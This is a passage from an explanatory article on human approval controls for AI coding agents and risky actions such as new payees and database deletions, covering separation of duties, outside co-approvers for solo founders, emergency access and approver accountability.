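The pressure to loosen review will probably grow. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. These are simulations, but a manager who believes them has a strong reason to approve faster. Many developers already skip checks. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning tools, 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project), according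 to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. If a developer skips this check, a colleague may still review the code later, but that reviewer is then the first person to read it carefully.

### Meeting a separation-of-duties rule

Regulators and auditors often require separation of duties. Forsgren and colleagues argue that this doesn't require a change board, though companies sometimes assume it does. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires separation of duties, but a colleague on the same team can review a change as long as they had no part in writing it. The team records the approval in the tool it already uses, and only an automated process may put the change into production. Auditors can then see which second person approved each change, and nobody has to wait for a fortnightly meeting.

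When an agent writes a change, anyone who instructed the agent helped write it, so the company records their names with the change and doesn't let them approve it. The company can show the auditor the same record for payments and administrator grants, along with the results of its planted requests. Those results are better evidence of whether the control works than signatures are.

### When there is no second person

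Small teams can often find a second approver in another department. If two of the three finance staff are away, the head of engineering can call a supplier and confirm an account number, which takes no knowledge of accounting.

A founder who works alone needs a second approver from outside the company. Her accountant could approve new payees, and an engineer she trusts could approve database deletions. Each gets a login that can only approve or refuse those actions. If each person again has a 1% chance of having their account stolen, a thief has a 1% chance of success when the founder is the only approver. If she adds two co-approvers, either of whom can approve, the thief needs her account and one of theirs, and the chance falls to about 0.02%. If each co-approver is available 90% of the time, at least one will be reachable 99% of the time.

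An outside approver who doesn't understand a request can still stop a thief by phoning the founder to ask whether she made it, but won't notice if she has chosen the wrong database. The approver may also see confidential information and want to be paid for being on call, so the founder should keep the list of actions that need outside approval short.

If she can't find anybody, she can still use caps and delays. A notice sent during the delay must go somewhere the thief can't reach. An email to the account he has broken into won't help, but a text to her phone might. One person can still cause the action, so these measures don't remove the single approval point, but the delay gives her a chance to stop a thief or notice her own mistake.

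### Emergencies

DORA recommends making the normal process quick enough to use in an emergency, which is often possible for code. For example, a company can keep two engineers on call, so that when the payment page breaks at 2 a.m., one asks an agent for a fix and the other reviews it. If each engineer is reachable 90% of the time, the reviewer will be missing in one emergency in ten. Adding a backup reviewer reduces the chance that nobody can review the fix to one in a hundred.

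Much of what people need to do in an emergency can be safe for one engineer to do alone, such as stopping an agent, cancelling a credential or going back to the last version that passed review. None of these actions releases unreviewed code to customers. The company has to allow them in advance, because the usual default of blocking an action when nobody answers the approval request would also block the engineer trying to stop the damage.

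For the remaining cases, the company sets up emergency access that covers named systems, expires after an hour and alerts every administrator when someone uses it. No agent can start it, and a person who wasn't involved reviews each use the next working day. It still lets one person act alone, so it should exclude permanent deletion, new payees and changes to the approval rules. Fraudsters often claim a payment is urgent, but a company can nearly always wait a day before paying a new supplier.

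The company should also count how often people use emergency access. Twice a year is probably reasonable. If engineers use it every week, either the normal process is too slow or they are bypassing it for convenience.

### Keeping someone responsible

Two approvers can each assume that the other checked, and each can blame the other if something goes wrong. The company can reduce both problems by assigning each approver a different check. For a new payee, one finance employee confirms that the company owes the money, and the other confirms that the account belongs to the supplier. If the money goes to a thief, the company can see from the record which check failed.

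AWS recommends recording each reviewer's identity, reasons and time of decision. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that approvers write a justification before they answer. Approvers will soon paste in the same justification every time, so it is better to ask for a fact they could only get by checking, such as the name of the person who answered the supplier's phone.

Someone also has to be accountable for the agent's work as a whole. In IMDA's case study of the accounting firm PwC, the owner of a report-writing agent remains accountable for its responsible use, while subject specialists review what it writes. The software company could name its finance director as the owner of payments and its head of engineering as the owner of deletions. Each would choose the rule, read the test results and explain any loss. An outside co-approver needs a written limit on their responsibility, because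 an accountant who agreed to confirm an account number hasn't agreed to judge whether the purchase was wise.

Responsibility can also make approvers too cautious. If the company punishes people for every planted request they miss, but never for refusing a good one, their safest choice is to refuse everything, and engineers will look for ways around the gate. The owner should count wrong refusals as well as missed planted requests.
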